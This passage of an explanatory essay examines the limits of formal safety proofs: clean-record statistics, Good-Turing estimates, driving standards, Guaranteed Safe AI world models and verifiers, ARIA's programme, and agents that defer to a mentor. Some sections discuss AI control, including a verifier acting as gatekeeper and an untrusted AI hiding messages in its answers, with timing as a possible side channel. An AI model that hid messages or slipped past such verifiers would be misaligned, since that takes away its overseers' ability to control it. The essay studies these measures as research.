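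The proof needs a correct equation for the boat's own motion, accurate estimates of the present disturbance, and a limit on how fast the disturbance can change. That limit may well hold for a current that builds up over several minutes, but it may fail when a floating log strikes the hull. The boat's calculated reachable set could then be wrong during the collision, when it matters. The proof replaces a bound on the disturbance's size with a bound on its rate of change, which someone still has to justify.

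### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the cart's monitor has raised no alarm in 3,000 runs. If each run independently has the same probability p of departing from the model, the chance of no departures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the upper limit for p at 95% confidence. The limit for n runs is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. A cart that makes 100 runs a day could therefore have this record and still depart from its model once every ten days on average.

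The limit assumes independent runs, but runs on the same floor in the same dry week are not independent evidence about rain. It holds for next year only if next year's runs have the same p. It also assumes that the monitor detects every departure. If the monitor detects one in ten, the same record supports only a weaker limit of 1%. The monitor never detects a falling crate, so 3,000 runs with no detected departure give no limit on how often crates fall.

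Engineers who keep a log of incidents can go further and estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a type nobody has recorded. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts this chance at

N₁/N,

where N is the number of incidents in the log and N₁ the number of types that occur in it exactly once. To see why, pick one incident from the log at random and ask whether its type occurs anywhere else in the log. The answer is no with probability N₁/N. The next incident is in almost the same position relative to the log as the one picked out, and on average the difference is at most 1/N. If a fleet of carts has logged 500 incidents, with eight types that occurred only once, the next incident has roughly a 1.6% chance of being something new.

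The estimate needs no likelihood for the missing types, unlike a calculation with the catch-all hypothesis. But it assumes that incidents arrive independently from a fixed mixture, and a new warehouse or a software change breaks that assumption.

The estimate also assumes that whoever keeps the log would recognize a new type of event. If the staff enter every weak stop as "slow braking", the first case of oil goes into the same category as last year's worn pads. If they instead record every incident in full detail, no two are alike, so every type has occurred once and the estimate is 100%. The estimate therefore depends on how the staff categorize incidents, and an event that nobody notices is logged as an ordinary run. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm a new type will do.

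### Where the bounds for cars come from

A carmaker can measure its own brakes, but a proof about traffic also needs bounds on what other road users will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set those bounds. IEEE, an engineering association, has since taken on part of the task. Its standard 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that a safety model for automated driving must take into account.

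IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the choice with a car approaching a pedestrian at the roadside. Would a human driver expect the pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment? Suppose the pedestrian stands 1 m from the car's path and could enter it at 3 m/s. The car would have a third of a second to stop. Even with no reaction time, braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in time only if it were travelling at 2.7 m/s (about 10 km/h) or less. A rule that covered every such jump would make city traffic drive very slowly wherever there is a pavement.

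According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard covers only assumptions about motion and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. To set values for such assumptions, *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits for road users' motion in four kinds of scenario from recorded traffic, and ties each limit to a measurable rate of occurrence. IEEE's companion guide (2024) explains how to choose and check such values, but IEEE's working group notes that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

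*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard does not guarantee that two cars that both conform to it are safe together. The standard has no procedure for assessing whether a car conforms, and it does not prescribe how the car itself should behave.

The model explicitly excludes the pedestrian's jump by limiting sideways speed, so anyone who thinks the limit is too low can raise it and calculate the effect on traffic. But a list of assumptions about how road users move has no entry for a mattress sliding off the roof of a van. Researchers can use recorded traffic to correct a limit more easily than to discover a missing entry, because they extract from the recordings the quantities they have already decided to bound.

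### Planning for "ontological uncertainty"

Safety engineers call gaps like the mattress *ontological uncertainty*, which *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) defines as complete ignorance, in the model, of a relevant aspect of the system. In the paper's example, astronomers with an accurate model of two planets see both planets move in a way the model cannot explain. The cause is a third planet. More precise measurements of the first two would have made the model more accurate but would not have added the third planet to it.

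Their engineering example is a camera whose software recognizes cars and pedestrians. In the safety analysis they add a third kind of object, "unknown", with a probability of 0.1. Unlike a model that lists only cars and pedestrians, this makes the gap visible to everyone who reads the analysis. The 0.1 is only illustrative, but a Good-Turing estimate from a fleet's records could replace it, subject to the same assumptions as before.

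The reliability of such numbers is open to dispute. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) quotes the economist Sheila Dow, who holds that a probability is measurable only if we know both the full range of outcomes and the structure that generates them. The Good-Turing estimate does not require the first condition, but it assumes a stable mixture, which is a version of the second. At the fourth of Dow's levels of uncertainty, engineers cannot assume that they know how the system works, and according to the paper they then have to rely largely on qualitative judgement.

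Gansch and Adee sort measures for handling uncertainty into four kinds. Engineers can prevent uncertainty, for instance by restricting where a vehicle may drive, or remove it by observing vehicles in use and extending the model after each surprise. They can also tolerate it by using overlapping sensors, or forecast how much remains before deciding on a release. Gansch and Adee doubt that tolerance helps much with ontological uncertainty, since designers can build in only what they know. They consider observation in use more suitable, although it reveals a gap in the model only after someone has encountered the missing event.

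They recommend prevention first, and for the cart it would work rather well. The engineer could fence off the track and keep everyone out while the cart is moving. The fence protects people from the crate, and also from a snapped cable or a loose wheel, whether or not anyone has thought of them. But the safety argument then has to assume that nobody climbs over the fence and nothing flies across it.

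## The dispute over complete world models for AI safety proofs

Some researchers want mathematical proofs of safety even for AI systems that run power grids or design medicines, which cannot be fenced off like a cart on a track. They and their critics disagree about whether a model of the outside world can include everything that matters.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it.

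Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. If the specification is that nobody gets hurt, a model of the cart that omits the crate doesn't qualify. But the definition includes no test for missing effects, so an engineer who has never thought of crates would believe her model qualified.

In the formal version, a world model is a function

m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

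where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(O × S) contains all probability distributions over the next observation and state. The P means that the model returns a set of these distributions instead of a single one.

Returning a set of distributions allows for *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, where nobody can assign a probability. Suppose an engineer knows that there may be oil on the floor but has no idea how likely it is. Her model includes one distribution for every probability of oil from 0 to 1, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. If the cart brakes 10 m from the wall, it crashes whenever there is oil, so the worst-case probability of a crash is 1. If it brakes 18 m from the wall, it stops in time even on oil, so the worst-case probability is 0.

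The sets S, A and O stay fixed. Even a model that returned every possible distribution would assign probabilities only to states in S, so it would be another version of the top element. If S records only the cart's four state variables, none of these distributions covers the crate.

Dalrymple and colleagues handle human behaviour in the same way. The model permits a set of behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. For example, the model might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at any moment. But if it describes people only by their positions, it cannot represent a pedestrian throwing a bottle.

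They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. The top rank goes to a specification that holds in all possible worlds and so needs no world model. But in the formal definition, every world model uses the same sets S, A and O, so "all possible worlds" means all the worlds these sets can describe.

They also suggest allowing for errors in the model. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system should be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For 99% confidence in a safe hour, engineers would need evidence that ε is below about 1 in 3.6 million.

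Some critics object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. A model does make a braking bound explicit, so anyone can read and dispute it, but it does not make explicit the assumption that a variable nobody included is irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a plan needs accurate predictions only for the course of action it follows, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way harm could occur.

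### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since changed the plan. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He no longer saw much need to fund a team developing specialised AI for the programme, because he expected general models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also dropped a planned second call for physical applications and is funding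 eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She wants a common mathematical language for many kinds of models, one that can express infinite-dimensional state spaces and both probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the goal as being able to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and she is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions.

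ARIA attributes the change of plan to the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that physical world models are impossible. But the programme will test its methods mainly on software and hardware, where engineers define much of the vocabulary, until it ends in late 2027. Its existing physical projects, such as one on medicine supply chains, will run to their planned end.

### Physics as a complete vocabulary

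Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, makes an argument that would eliminate ontological closure. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. The theories may fail near black holes or at energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts, but a chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. Oil, moving gates and falling crates are all arrangements of known particles, so a model of those particles could express all of them, along with accidents nobody has imagined.

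Dalrymple and colleagues rank highly those models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law. Every step that physics permits must have a counterpart in such a model. Comparing the model with physics could therefore expose the missing crate, as comparison with a circuit exposed the gap in the processor's contract. The specification must also keep the system within conditions where physical theories are known to be accurate.

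This argument is strong as a claim about what particle physics can express. One critic doubted that anyone could predict from particle physics how water freezes under pressure without first studying real ice, but that objection is about what people can calculate.

The laws only determine what follows from a starting state, which somebody has to supply. Andrew Dickson, a critic of Guaranteed Safe AI, points out that Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped one millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. Ammann replies that a sound model doesn't need an exact starting state, because it can allow for a set of possible starting states.

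The set of particle arrangements in which the cart is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s would be enormous. It includes warehouses with oil on the floor, a moving gate or a bomb under the track. To prove anything, the engineer has to add a condition on the starting state that excludes most of these arrangements, as the model's vocabulary did before. She also has to exclude influences from outside. The speed of light alone rules out very few of them, because light travels about 530,000 km in the 1.77 s the cart takes to stop, which is farther than the distance to the Moon.

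The physical vocabulary still helps because it lets the engineer exclude things without naming each one. She could require that no loose matter heavier than a gram be within 20 m of the track. This rules out oil spills, unsecured crates and objects nobody has thought of, and an inspector can check it.

Calculation is another obstacle. Describing the quantum state of 300 particles with two possible values each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 followed a single minimal cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 simulated minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody has derived the braking of a real cart from particle physics. Engineers therefore use simpler equations, which they usually justify by experiment.

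A complete physical model would include every injury without labelling it as an injury. The engineer would still have to define the unsafe set as a set of particle arrangements, and nobody has a formula for an injured person in those terms. Dalrymple and colleagues consider, as one option, a specification that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts in physical states. The proof would then cover whatever the networks classified as an injury. If the networks failed to recognise some kind of injury, the specification would permit it even though the physical model could express it.

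Omohundro also appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that any safety property a system has must have a proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying the axioms. Suppose the cart's brakes always decelerate it at 8 m/s², while the axioms specify only a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². The cart stops before the wall, but the axioms can't be used to prove this because a cart that needs 11 m to stop also satisfies them.

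His practical proposals don't depend on simulating the world. For a machine that synthesises DNA, he suggests that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and that the machine provably refuse all others. This reverses default closure, since the machine blocks anything unlisted instead of treating it as harmless. The proof doesn't require predicting what a new virus would do, but it relies on the board's judgement.

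### Dickson's objections and Ammann's reply

Dickson argued in 2024 that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are unlikely in the near term. He drew a comparison with the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers had used formal verification to check the landing software. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the program would not reduce the rest.

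He sees no adequate model for threats that involve people. A chatbot's answer might mislead somebody, but the modeller can't know who will read it, so she doesn't know whose mind to model. Another critic asked how anyone could prove that a series of ordinary requests from a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The harm would occur in a system that the proof's model doesn't contain.

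Ammann replied in January 2025 that a model can be sound without being exact, for example if it predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. She also mentioned a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that beats most people. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. She acknowledged that this approximation has no certified error bound, so the example shows that a simple model can be useful but not that it is sound.

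Dickson and Ammann disagree most clearly about viruses. Dickson believes that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body over several years. Ammann would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, looking for a pair that lets the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that would take 30,000 small simulations. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect anyone, whatever it might do inside a cell. Ammann accepts that the test would also block some useful gene therapies.

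This is a good use of over-approximation, but it depends on what counts as a way into a cell. HIV normally needs two different surface proteins to enter one, so a test that considers only one pair at a time could miss it. The test also leaves out Dickson's other example, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell.

Ammann also proposes checking the model during operation and switching to a simpler backup controller when observations contradict the model. In one design, an advanced controller stays in charge only while the backup could still bring the system to safety, which requires looking just two steps ahead. But engineers use the same model to calculate what the backup can do, so that calculation may also be wrong if oil has weakened the brakes.

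Another of her suggestions covers dangers that nobody has named. An untrusted AI might hide a message in its answer. If the verifier proves that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. With 1,000 acceptable answers, its choice could convey about ten bits. Like the device-independent proofs in cryptography, this proof limits how much information passes through an interface without describing what is behind it. It also assumes the AI can't send information in other ways, such as by varying how long it takes to answer.

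Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. She also limits it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles. An AI that could do so might cause harm through an effect that even physicists have no terms to describe.

### Hypotheses about only part of the world

Other researchers have designed agents for a world that none of the agents' complete models describes correctly. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each assigning a probability to every possible sequence of observations. Guarantees about such agents usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that constrain only part of what happens.

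Suppose an agent observes a sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits are always 0, while the odd-numbered ones come from a process too complex for the agent to model. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set H of all probability distributions in which every even-numbered bit is 0. In these distributions the odd-numbered bits can be random, follow any pattern or come from an adversary.

The agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

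max over π of min over μ in H of E(U),

where E(U) is the expected utility of policy π under distribution μ. Suppose the agent can bet on each bit, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or pass and get nothing. On even-numbered bits it bets on 0 and always wins. On odd-numbered bits any definite bet might lose, so it passes. Over 100 bits it earns 50, whatever the odd-numbered bits turn out to be.

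To update such a hypothesis, the agent must not only apply Bayes' rule but also track how likely each distribution made the past observations and what utility it could have expected had events gone differently. Otherwise, its later choices may contradict the plan that was best at the start.

An agent can also learn which of several partial hypotheses is true. The usual performance guarantees assume that at least one of the hypotheses is true and that the agent can recover from mistakes it makes while learning.

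The hypothesis leaves the values of the odd-numbered bits open but still requires every observation to be a bit. If a crate falls without changing any bit, none of the distributions distinguishes that event from a safe run. The agent's utility must also reflect the harm. A hypothesis that constrains nothing is again the top element. It is always true, but it can guarantee the agent only what it would get by passing every time.

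These partial hypotheses resemble the sets of distributions in Guaranteed Safe AI, and Ammann mentions infra-Bayesian probability as one way to represent Knightian uncertainty in world models. ARIA lists a now-closed project, led by Kosoy, on the learning theory of AI safety.

### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proved a theorem that protects against events nobody has listed. Their idealised agent gives each world model in a list a weight, which it updates by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the models in order of weight, highest first, until their total exceeds a threshold β. With weights of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% and β = 0.9, it would take the first three. It then finds the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. It hands the step over to a *mentor*, such as a human, when the mentor might do sufficiently better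 than that worst case.

For any suitable class of events and any small δ, the designers can choose β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes an event in the class unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to know which events in the class are dangerous.

The proof uses pessimistic copies of the true model. For each event E, the list includes a copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the copy from the true model, so the ratio of their weights stays at c.

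Let w be the true model's initial weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δw, so the copy's weight stays at or above cδw until E happens. If β is greater than 1 − cδw, the models the agent ignores together weigh less than cδw, so the copy can't be one of them. The worst case for an action that brings about E is then no further reward, which is the lowest possible value, and the agent either finds a better action or leaves the step to the mentor.

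This can require extreme caution. If w is 1%, c is 10% and δ is 1%, β must exceed 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it hands a step over to the mentor falls towards zero.

The theorem has several premises:

- The true model is on the agent's list and has a positive weight.
- The list contains a pessimistic copy for every event in the class, with enough weight.
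- The agent's record of actions, observations and rewards shows whether an event has happened.
- A mentor is available whenever the agent defers.
- The agent has enough computing power to compare all these models.

If the cart has a camera pointed at its load, the theorem can protect against a falling crate even if nobody has ever mentioned crates. Without the camera, a crate can fall and not appear in the record. The theorem also stops protecting against falling crates if the mentor lets one fall even once and the rewards continue.

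The choice of class matters too. Almost any event is unprecedented if described in enough detail. For example, a cart may never before have passed a blue box at 3:07 on a rainy Tuesday. A class with many such events makes the agent defer more often, while a small class may leave out dangerous events. Infra-Bayesianism tries to weaken the first premise, because that premise requires a complete and correct model of everything the agent observes.

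### Disagreements about the facts and about the word "guarantee"

For Dickson, a guarantee against a serious threat means near-certainty about what happens in the physical world. He points out that a 1% chance that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen would be far too high. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker results as guarantees, including a proven upper limit on the probability of harm and even an estimate that approaches such a limit as computation continues. All the guarantees they accept are relative to a world model.

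Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, favours monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but when it depends on a model, a monitor can still check the model. Even some supporters find the name "guaranteed safe" misleading, and Ammann does not promise complete safety. This part of the dispute would disappear if everyone stated that the guarantee holds only if the world model is sound.

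The disagreement about which models people can build is factual. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can produce sound models narrow enough to prove useful safety properties. Ammann expects such models in many fields, though she agrees with the critics about chatbots. The virus test could show who is right about one part of biology, but it remains a proposal.

They also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to speed up proofs, but thought it would help greatly with modelling only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. The AI agents behind SafeJIT have since written a model of a Linux process, which already helps substantially with modelling computers. A reviewer could recognise that the instruction cache was missing from the model because engineers had designed and documented the cache, but nobody has comparable documentation for a human body or a society.

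A public trial could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would publish a world model and a safety proof for a physical system, then invite outsiders to make the system do something the model excludes. Hatfield-Dodds has said he would welcome a demonstration project. ARIA's cancelled second round of physical applications might have provided one.
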